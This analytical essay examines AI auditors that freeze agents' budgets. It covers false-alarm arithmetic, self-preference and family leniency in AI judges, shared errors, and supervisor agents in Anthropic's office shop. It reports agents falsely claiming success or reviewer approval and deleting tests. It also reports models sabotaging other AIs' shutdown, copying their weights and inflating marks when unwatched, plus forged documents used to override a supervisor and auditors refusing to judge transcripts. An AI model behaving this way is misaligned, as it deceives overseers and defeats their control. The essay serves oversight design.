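In the rerun, Hall and Thompson tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label any transcripts. They suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Opus 4.8 had done the same job, so a firm that routinely upgraded its auditor from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could have lost its detection as soon as it switched. Seeded tests would reveal a blanket refusal on the first day, but a partial refusal is harder to spot. If the auditor declined a random 10% of transcripts, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 72%, but it would fall much further if the auditor mostly declined transcripts that mention hacking or stolen passwords. The firm also has to decide in advance whether a task continues when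 its auditor refuses to judge it.

MALT has no category for misuse of a budget. Renting servers for a private purpose leaves a record, as reward hacking does, so an auditor might catch most of it. Deciding whether a task needed a slightly larger server seems closer to detecting sandbagging, because the transcript may not contain the answer. An overall detection rate of 80% is therefore a plausible guess for the firm with 10,000 tasks a day, though nobody has measured it.

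### Why most freezes hit innocent tasks

At these rates, a single auditor freezes 80 offending tasks and 495 innocent ones a day, as in the earlier comparison of one auditor with two. Only about 14% of the tasks it freezes are violations, but that is still much better than picking tasks at random, since 1% of all tasks are violations.

If *v* is the share of tasks that break the rules, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of freezes that are right is

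$$\frac{vd}{vd+(1-v)f}$$

For the firm's 10,000 tasks, the same auditor gives very different results depending on *v*:

| Tasks that break the rules | Offending tasks frozen | Innocent tasks frozen | Freezes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 6% | 480 | 470 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

Most freezes are correct only if agents break the rules in at least about 6% of tasks. Deterring violations therefore raises the share of freezes that are wrong. If the threat of a freeze cuts the violation rate from 1% to 0.1%, the firm will see about 60 wrong freezes for every correct one, and its staff may conclude that the auditor is broken.

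Lowering the false-alarm rate would increase the share of correct freezes far more than raising the detection rate. An auditor that caught all 100 violations would still freeze 495 innocent tasks, and the share of correct freezes would rise only from 14% to 17%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.8% instead, half the freezes would be correct, and at 0.09%, 90% would be. METR says there is still "significant room for improvement" where a user can accept only a very small number of false positives.

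Raising the freeze threshold from 5 to 9 would do little to lower the rate if a firm's auditors score like METR's, which rarely gave anything between 0 and 10. Thresholds also don't carry over from one auditor to another. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a comparison of models on 2,904 coding transcripts, with failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions inserted into real sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give severe scores, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models gave more conservative ones. A firm that switches models but keeps its threshold may therefore see the number of freezes rise or fall sharply even though its agents behave as before.

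The 5% false-alarm rate may also understate the risk for an auditor that works while tasks run. METR's auditors judged finished transcripts, but a freeze has to come earlier, so the auditor must read each transcript several times as it grows. If each reading carried an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, an honest task read ten times would have a 40% chance of a false freeze. The real figure should be lower, because successive readings cover much of the same text and their errors will overlap. In the worst case, though, keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% requires a rate of about 0.5% per reading.

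METR also measured the false-alarm rate on unusually clean honest transcripts, leaving out runs with other kinds of misbehaviour. When it included those runs, false positives increased. An auditor looking for reward hacking tended to flag sandbagging too, and vice versa. In a firm, many tasks will be unusual without breaking the rule in question, and the auditor may freeze the budgets for some of them.

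### Adding a second review

Most of the false freezes disappear if someone checks the flagged tasks before a freeze takes effect. At ten minutes per task, checking all 575 would take 96 hours, or a full day's work for 12 people. If the reviewers judge 90% of both the offending and the innocent tasks correctly, 72 offending tasks and about 50 innocent ones would be frozen, so 59% of the freezes would be correct.

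A second AI auditor would be cheaper. In the earlier calculation for two auditors that must agree, the pair froze 64 offending and 25 innocent tasks if their errors were independent, so 72% of the freezes were right. If the correlation was 0.5, the pair froze 72 offending and 260 innocent tasks, and only 22% of the freezes were right. Asking the same model again would probably give a result near the 22% end of this range. METR tried taking several yes-or-no votes from its monitor and using the share of "yes" votes as the score. This was expensive and performed no better in initial tests than a single score from 0 to 10.

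Reviewing before the freeze also lets the offending agent keep working while its case waits. An agent that spends $1 a minute on servers would reach its $50 cap before a reviewer with an hour's backlog opened the transcript. The firm could freeze first and review later, but that would delay 495 tasks with no misconduct every day. Freezing first makes sense where a delay does little harm. Elsewhere, the firm might allow a freeze only after a person has looked at the evidence, or let the auditor block particular actions, such as new purchases.

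### Training an auditor to hold back

Developers can also train an auditor to raise fewer false alarms, but rewarding it simply for finding problems has the opposite effect. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models by questioning them. Some of those models had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. They first tried a reward based on how concerning the auditor's findings were, and then a simple pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established, much as economic theory predicts for an auditor paid for every freeze.

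Two changes fixed most of the problem. A judge now compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one, and the training included models with nothing to find. Rosu and Wang report that these benign cases were necessary to keep false positives low. Half of the training for their best version was this kind of calibration. It scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives and 72.7 on audit quality, where the much larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. So, at least in this setting, an auditor could learn to avoid false positives without getting worse at finding problems.

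The result may not carry over to freezes, because these auditors could ask questions, which an auditor that only reads transcripts cannot do, and they were looking for a hidden instruction, which is a fairly definite target. Rosu and Wang also cite work showing that current auditing systems largely fail against models trained to resist them. But if similar training brought the false-alarm rate for transcripts down to 0.4%, the firm's auditor would freeze about 40 innocent tasks a day instead of 495, and two thirds of its freezes would be correct. Any firm that trains its own auditor should therefore include plenty of honest work in the training data, probably more than half, since 99% of its real tasks are honest.

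### Measuring how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misconduct, because the false alarms pile up as the threshold falls. They find the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate doesn't require knowing which flagged tasks are guilty, because a firm that knows its auditor's error rates can correct for them. If the auditor flags a share *q* of all tasks, the violation rate is

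$$v = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

The firm's auditor flags 575 of 10,000 tasks, or 5.75%. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.75%, and dividing by 75% gives a violation rate of 1%. If the auditor flags 650 tasks a day the following month, the rate has doubled to 2%. Chance can move a single day's estimate by up to about 0.6 percentage points either way, but a month's estimate by only about 0.1.

However, more data won't remove an error in *f*. With 1,014 honest transcripts, METR can measure a false-alarm rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the firm's true false-alarm rate were 3.7%, the same 575 flags would imply a violation rate of 2.7%. If it were 6.3%, the expected number of false alarms alone would exceed 575, so the data would be consistent with no violations. When 20% of tasks break the rules, the same uncertainty gives an estimate between 18.6% and 21.4%. Hall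 and Thompson's conclusion therefore seems right for common misconduct and for comparisons over time with the same auditor, but too optimistic for a single estimate of rare misconduct.

When misconduct is rare, the firm can estimate its rate more accurately by having people check a random sample of flagged tasks. Of 100 tasks checked, about 14 should be real violations, which puts the violation rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.5%, allowing for chance. Checking 1,000 flagged tasks over several days narrows the range to 0.85% to 1.15%. This method doesn't require the firm to know the false-alarm rate, but the firm still needs seeded tests to estimate how many violations the auditor misses.

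*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from coding agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. AI alone did much of the checking. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of overselling success, and around 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted a test that it couldn't get to work. Others changed the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

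If 2% of sessions contain misconduct, a first pass that wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about as many false cases as real ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a method that reduces this risk in several steps. Anthropic's model Claude Fable drafted detailed criteria for each behaviour, and people reviewed and rewrote them. The team then tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, revised them after spot checks and compared the results with a small set of transcripts labelled by hand. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically reviewed every case that the first pass had flagged as severe. This last step can only remove cases, so it cannot catch violations that the first pass missed.

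These sessions suggest that the firm's assumed violation rate of 1% is plausible, although overselling success is different from misusing a budget. Because agents made false claims of approval, software that needs a reviewer's approval before it releases money should get the verdict directly from the reviewer, never from the agent.

### Misconduct that involves several tasks or agents

An auditor that judges one transcript at a time can miss a violation that no single transcript contains. An agent that buys a $10 software licence may be doing its job, but if agents buy the same licence in 300 tasks on the same day, something is wrong. Stein, Brown and colleagues write in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that such failures occur in covert sabotage and reward hacking, among other settings, and that simply letting an AI agent search a large collection of transcripts doesn't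 scale. METR similarly says that sandbagging may become visible only when someone compares an agent's results across many tasks. An auditor with the power to freeze budgets should therefore also see totals, such as each model's spending by supplier and its success rate by type of task.

When several agents work on the same task, the auditor must also decide which of them to freeze. Suppose a researcher agent invents a price, an analyst agent uses it in a forecast, a planner agent turns the forecast into an order, and a buyer agent spends $40 on the wrong thing. The loss shows up in the buyer's transcript. Freezing the buyer stops the purchase but leaves the researcher free to mislead the next buyer.

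In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study where in such a chain to place a limited number of audits. An audit at the end has to cover a long record in which the source of the failure may be hard to find, and the firm may have to redo all the work. An auditor that checks every exchange can locate a fault precisely, but it uses most of its tokens on harmless exchanges.

BRA-Audit gives each agent's output *u* a weight:

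$$w(u) = \text{rounds since the agent's last audit} \times (1 + \text{later outputs that depend on } u)$$

In the example, each agent depends on the one before it. If none has gone more than one round without an audit, the weights are 4 for the researcher, 3 for the analyst, 2 for the planner and 1 for the buyer. The auditor reads backwards from the chosen output until it reaches a point that has already passed an audit. Auditing the analyst therefore covers 4 + 3 = 7 units of unchecked weight and keeps them from passing to two later agents, the planner and the buyer, so the benefit is 7 × 2 = 14. The benefit is 4 × 3 = 12 for the researcher, 9 for the planner and 0 for the buyer, so the analyst is audited first. If the researcher had gone three rounds without an audit, its weight would be 12 and its benefit 36, compared with 30 for the analyst, so the researcher would be audited first.

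The software repeats this calculation until it uses up its audit quota, always reserving one audit for the final result. When an audit finds a problem, the software blocks the affected output, rolls back the work that depended on it and has the agents redo that part. An audit at the end leaves four suspects, while an audit of the analyst leaves two, and the auditor still has to work out which of them was at fault.

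Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the method on five coordination problems, such as electing a leader, with some agents feeding bad information to the others. The results, averaged over the five problems, were as follows:

| Setup | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.82 | 26,700 |
| Attack, no auditor | 0.44 | 39,500 |
| Attack, GuardAgent | 0.57 | 42,800 |
| Attack, AuditAgent | 0.71 | 48,400 |
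| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54,500 |
| Attack, TrinityGuard | 0.76 | 55,000 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.84 | 65,800 |
| Attack, debate among agents | 0.87 | 76,100 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to its level before the attack with 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, and 28% fewer than debate. Across all the experiments, it used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than heavier methods like these. It still used 38% more tokens than the attacked team did without an auditor. With PeerGuard or debate, the attacked team scored slightly higher than it did with no attack, presumably because the extra checking also corrected honest mistakes.

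The scores measure how well the team did its task, not how often the auditor identified the right agent or rolled back good work, so a firm can't use them to estimate how many freezes would be justified. The method also treats an output that passes an audit as trusted for the rest of the round, and later audits stop when they reach it. If an auditor misses 20% of violations, some bad outputs will be marked as trusted, and everything built on them will look better checked than it is. A firm that expects deliberate misconduct as well as errors should set aside part of its audit quota for random checks that ignore earlier verdicts.

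## Whether AI auditors favour the agents they judge

An auditor that misses 20% of all violations may miss 10% of those that other developers' models commit and 30% of those that models like itself commit. That pattern would look like capture, but it could have several causes. Suppose an agent rents a larger server than its task needs, and the auditor clears it. There are at least four possible reasons:

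- The auditor runs on the same model as the agent and rates its own output too highly (self-preference).
- The auditor runs on a different model from the same family and rates that family's output too highly (same-family leniency).
- Both models learned from similar data that such tasks need a large server (a shared blind spot).
- The auditor recognises the violation but clears the agent to save it from being stopped (peer protection).

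### Preferring one's own output

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model, without being told who wrote which. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

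A model might also prefer its own summary because it is better. That can't explain every case, because when two models each prefer their own summary to the other's, at least one is wrong. But it could explain much of the preference, so later experiments used tasks with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified, because their answers were better. Models still favoured some of their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they were bad at, and did so less when they wrote out longer reasoning before the verdict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a model gives its own output.

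A model that can't solve a problem will also judge other models' answers to it badly, so some of its mistaken votes for itself come from inability rather than bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's votes when one of the answers was its own with its votes when another model's answer replaced it. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these made up about 90% of the total self-preference measured. The bias therefore seems real, but it affects fewer cases than the earlier work suggested.

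Hiding the agent's name from the auditor probably won't remove favouritism. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models rank their own medical answers with how outside judges rank the same answers. Every model ranked itself more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Revealing who wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

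### Judging an action the model has just taken

An auditor usually judges one transcript instead of choosing between two answers. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had a model rate the same action and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In one version, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from a user. In the other, it was part of the model's own earlier output, and the model rated it in a follow-up.

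GPT-5 wrote patches for software bugs and then rated them. In a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a random working patch above a random failing one. That chance fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it rated the patch in the same turn. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself.

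Since the action was identical in both versions, its quality can't explain the difference. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the follow-up format, its accuracy stayed at 99%, which suggests that the format alone doesn't make models more generous. Telling a model that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

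Developers can easily avoid the bias by moving the transcript to a new conversation, but some may be tempted not to because a follow-up question costs less when the provider can reuse text it has already processed. Seeded tests could also miss the bias if someone else wrote the planted violations, because the model isn't judging its own actions. It may pass all 59 tests and still approve its own violations. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long transcripts is uncertain. They also point out that these models were very unlikely to be scheming, so a model's leniency towards itself is weak evidence of scheming.

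### Leniency towards the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured leniency between different models of one family. Models from four open-weight families judged one another's answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others, but a judge from the best family will look biased even if it is perfectly fair. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

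| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Leniency (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi are equally lenient towards their own families, although the obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The average leniency is 6.7 points. Llama's leniency differs slightly from the gap between its percentages because of rounding.

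Quality could still matter if a judge detects real strengths in its family's answers that other judges miss. Accounting for the verdicts of human annotators barely changed the result, although the annotators agreed with each other on only two thirds of the answers. Familiarity is a better explanation. Judges assigned each word fragment in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the leniency. The judges were also unreliable in general, changing their verdict in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed.

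Naming the model family has a less predictable effect. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a small experiment, gave three open-weight models identical code under different author names and asked them whether to accept it or send it for testing. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient on code with OpenAI names, while Qwen, when instructed in English, was strictest on its own family. The effect of some names on Qwen reversed when the instructions were in Polish. A firm should therefore remove model names from transcripts to avoid this noise, though the familiar style will remain.

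These experiments involve comparing answers or reviewing code, so a 6.7-point preference between two answers doesn't mean an auditor misses 6.7% more violations. Hall and Thompson, who tested AI auditors on METR's transcripts, are only beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, and they treat the question as open.

A firm can run a version of Awuni's experiment with planted violations. Suppose it uses agents from developers A and B and has an auditor from each developer read the same transcripts, with these results:

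| | Violations caught in A's transcripts | Violations caught in B's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor from A | 76% | 84% |
| Auditor from B | 80% | 74% |

Developer A's agents do 4 points better with their own developer's auditor than with the other one, and developer B's do 10 points better, so the average leniency is 7 points. If one auditor is better than the other, that raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. With 100 violations from each developer, a 7-point result could still be chance, but with 400 that would be very unlikely. Each developer's own models have to write the transcripts, for example after being instructed to break a rule, because leniency that depends on familiar text won't appear in text from a third model.

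### Blind spots that models share

An auditor that favours no agent will still clear a violation if it makes the same mistake as the agent it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

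Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and the leaderboard would count it as an error. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted various jobs, and the models tended to deviate from human ratings in the same direction. But accurate models would also do this if the human rating was wrong.

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than models from different companies on the four-option questions, and 6.6 points more often on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more than company on the four-option questions, where the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

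Simply counting how often two auditors agree would overstate their similarity, because two accurate auditors agree on most cases just by being right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases on which both auditors are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the earlier example, each auditor catches 80 of 100 violations. If their errors were independent, they would both catch the same 64 and both miss the same 4, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 68%. With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, they both catch the same 72 and both miss the same 12, so *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 84%. This makes *k* 16/32, or 0.5, which equals *ρ* whenever the two auditors are equally accurate.

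*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to questions with several possible wrong answers. Suppose the two auditors must now identify which of four agents caused a loss, again with 80 right answers each and 12 shared misses. If they blame the same innocent agent in only 6 of those 12, they agree on 72 + 6 = 78 cases. Two independent auditors would agree on 64 right answers and about 1.3 wrong ones, so the similarity is (78 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.37. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options still count as similar.

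Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After accounting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and the effect was larger for small judges.

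The paper calls this affinity bias, after human interviewers' tendency to favour candidates who resemble them. But Kim and colleagues describe a mechanism that requires no favouritism. A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so it will accept any mistake it shares. Which explanation is right matters because outside evidence would help against shared mistakes. An auditor that overestimates how large a server a task needs might change its verdict if it could see how much of the server the agent used.

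Goel and colleagues also find that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. That is a bad sign for auditing, although exam questions are quite different from agents' transcripts. Both this study and Kim's also used models that are now at least a year old.

### Protecting another AI from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another AI when nobody had asked them to. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios. In one, a model marks 20 answers by another agent under a company policy of shutting down any agent that scores below 80%. An honest mark would fall below that threshold. In other scenarios, the model can edit the file that controls the shutdown, or has to clear a server that holds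 the other agent's weights.

The researchers kept the task the same but varied what the model remembered about the other agent, which had earned a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 in earlier games. All the models protected the other agent to some extent, even when it had been uncooperative, and generally did so more when it had been cooperative. Neither a general wish to avoid losing files nor careless marking would explain this difference.

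In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied an agent's weights to another server in up to 97%. An auditor that can only return a verdict can do neither, but it can inflate marks, which some models also did. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. In some cases, a model inflated marks only when it thought people weren't watching. Such a model could pass any seeded test that it recognised. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a shutdown, which a firm would at least notice.

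Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The models may be playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or overgeneralising a rule against causing harm. Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal, but Song says her prompts didn't stress it.

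An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran that model with the same setup, their results had changed too, possibly because Google had altered the model. A firm that rents its auditor from a provider would therefore have to repeat its tests regularly, even if it had changed nothing itself.

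The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation and supports the idea that models avoid verdicts that would harm someone. The firm still has a similar problem, because the auditor becomes more lenient as the consequences of its verdict become more severe.

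A freeze is milder than a shutdown, so these rates may overstate the problem for freezes. A firm could test this by giving its auditor the same transcripts with different stated consequences, such as a note in a log, a freeze or permanent deletion. If the verdicts become more lenient as the consequences get worse, the auditor shouldn't know the consequences of its verdict. It could return a score for the gate to compare with a threshold that the auditor never sees. The firm could also start each audit without any memory of the agent, but this would probably help only a little, because the models also protected uncooperative agents.

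### Using an auditor from another developer

The usual remedy is to buy the agents from one developer and the auditor from another. This rules out self-preference and should reduce leniency towards models from the same family. It also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when one company sells both, although a competitor might have an incentive to build an auditor that freezes its rival's agents too often.

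Switching to another company's model would do much less about shared blind spots. If two models from the same company agree on a wrong answer about 62% of the time, replacing one with an equally accurate model from another company would lower that only to about 60%. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that reserving one model family for judging may leave some bias in place, because different developers train on overlapping text. Changing developers probably won't prevent peer protection either, because models also protected human employees.

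The remedy can backfire if the outside model is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, because a judge can't identify the right answer to a question it gets wrong. A weak auditor may similarly freeze good work it can't assess. In Goel's experiments, small judges also showed the strongest preference for models similar to themselves.

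Suppose leniency lowers an auditor's detection rate from 80% to 73% when it judges agents of its own family. If all the firm's agents belong to that family, replacing the auditor with an impartial outside one that catches 80% of violations would stop 7 more a day. An impartial auditor that catches only 70% would stop 3 fewer. False alarms matter even more. If the outside auditor's false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, it freezes 99 more honest tasks a day. Even if it catches 80% of violations, that is about 14 more honest tasks frozen for each extra violation stopped.

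A firm should choose an auditor from an outside developer when it performs about as well as the best one from the agents' own developer. If the outside model is clearly weaker, it seems better to keep the stronger auditor, run it in a separate conversation and give it evidence that the agents didn't write, such as network logs and invoices. The outside model can still read a sample of the same transcripts, and people can check the cases where the two disagree. The firm also needs to recheck cases that both models have cleared.

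## Trials in which one agent supervised others

Most of the auditors tested so far only returned a verdict, with no consequences for the agents they judged. In a few trials, an AI agent or a set of automatic rules had power over other agents while those agents worked.

### An AI chief executive for an office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described it as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling goods below cost.

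Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had a supervisor agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel. Seymour wrote in one message, "All financial decisions require CEO approval." Anthropic doesn't say whether any software enforced this rule.

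After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount only cuts into the profit margin.

A shop can lose more money by giving fewer discounts if it also gives more refunds. Suppose it sells $20 items and gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds a week, which costs it $400. If it cuts the discounts to 20 but triples the refunds to 30, the cost rises to $640. An auditor agent that restricts one kind of spending could likewise increase waste in another, so a firm should judge the auditor by total losses.

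Anthropic, however, reports counts rather than shares of sales, and the shop was opening in New York and London during this phase. If sales also tripled, refunds per sale didn't change, and discounts per sale fell by more than 80%. The 89% approval rate is also hard to interpret. Claudius may have stopped making its worst requests because it expected Seymour to refuse them, in which case Seymour had some effect that the approval rate doesn't measure.

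### Why the shop made money

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop's weekly results went from heavy losses in April and May 2025 to steady profits from October. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour. It gives much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

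Better tools also helped Claudius, which could now always see what it had paid for an item and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also assigned custom merchandise to a separate agent, Clothius, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius was more useful than the supervisor, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

No one can tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them together and had no comparison group. The models improved, the instructions changed, and staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these could have reduced discounts without Seymour's supervision. The shop might have made more or less money without Seymour. Anthropic could have measured Seymour's effect by randomly switching it on or off each week in each of its shops and changing nothing else.

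Seymour's approvals are more informative than the profits. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes Seymour's blind spots to its running on the same model as Claudius. This fits the evidence on shared errors, though a model from another company might also have missed such an obscure law.

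The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions. An auditor that can read transcripts but can't reply to the agents it audits wouldn't have this problem.

### How people got around the supervisor

Customers could undermine Seymour without dealing with it. While Claudius was running a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an Anthropic employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed this without evidence. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people in charge of the project had to give the post back to Seymour.

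The Wall Street Journal hosted a vending machine run by an AI agent, Claudius, for three weeks in late 2025. The first version had no supervisor and ended up more than $1,000 in the red after nearly 70 journalists gained access to it. Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a supervising agent, Seymour, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Because the model and the supervisor changed at the same time, it is unclear which caused the refusals.

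The improvement ended after a reporter gave Claudius forged company documents stating that the board had suspended Seymour's power of approval and told the shop to stop selling for profit. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the news after they discussed it, and everything became free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its instructions because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers.

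Seymour heard about the supposed board decision from the agent it was meant to control, in the channel they used for everyday business. Under the same arrangement, a supervised agent could tell an auditor agent that management had lifted a freeze. The auditor should treat such a message as evidence about the agent, never as an instruction. Orders that change the auditor's powers need a separate channel, and the system that controls spending should check who sent them.

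A gate can stop a deceived auditor from releasing money, but it can't make the auditor keep freezing tasks. An auditor that believed its authority had been suspended would let everything through. Seeded tests would reveal this quickly. Starting each audit in a new conversation would also help, because a false claim in one transcript couldn't carry over to the next, and the auditor wouldn't lose track of its instructions over weeks of messages.

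Andon Labs' vending machine experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In each, a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Because all of these businesses have a lead agent, they can't show how the sub-agents would behave without one.

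### A manager that can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes a paired experiment that avoids the main weakness of Project Vend. Two teams of AI agents each wrote one market report on each of 43 gaming laptops, for a total of 86 runs. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same model in each role. One team's manager could reject work and order up to two revisions, while the other's could only comment. Five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

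The team whose manager had more power wrote slightly worse reports and used 51.5% more tokens. Its reports averaged 4.62 for usefulness, compared with 4.72 for the other team's (*d* = 0.42, *p* = 0.009, where *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). They were also less clear (*d* = 0.34, *p* = 0.03). Some of the extra tokens may have gone to reading rather than revising, because the more powerful manager reviewed the whole record after every step, while the other read only the latest output.

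The revisions seem to have caused the loss of quality. The writer's first draft was about as good as the other team's report, but the final versions contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment doesn't show this, because both teams got nearly all the checkable facts right, so a manager had little to improve.

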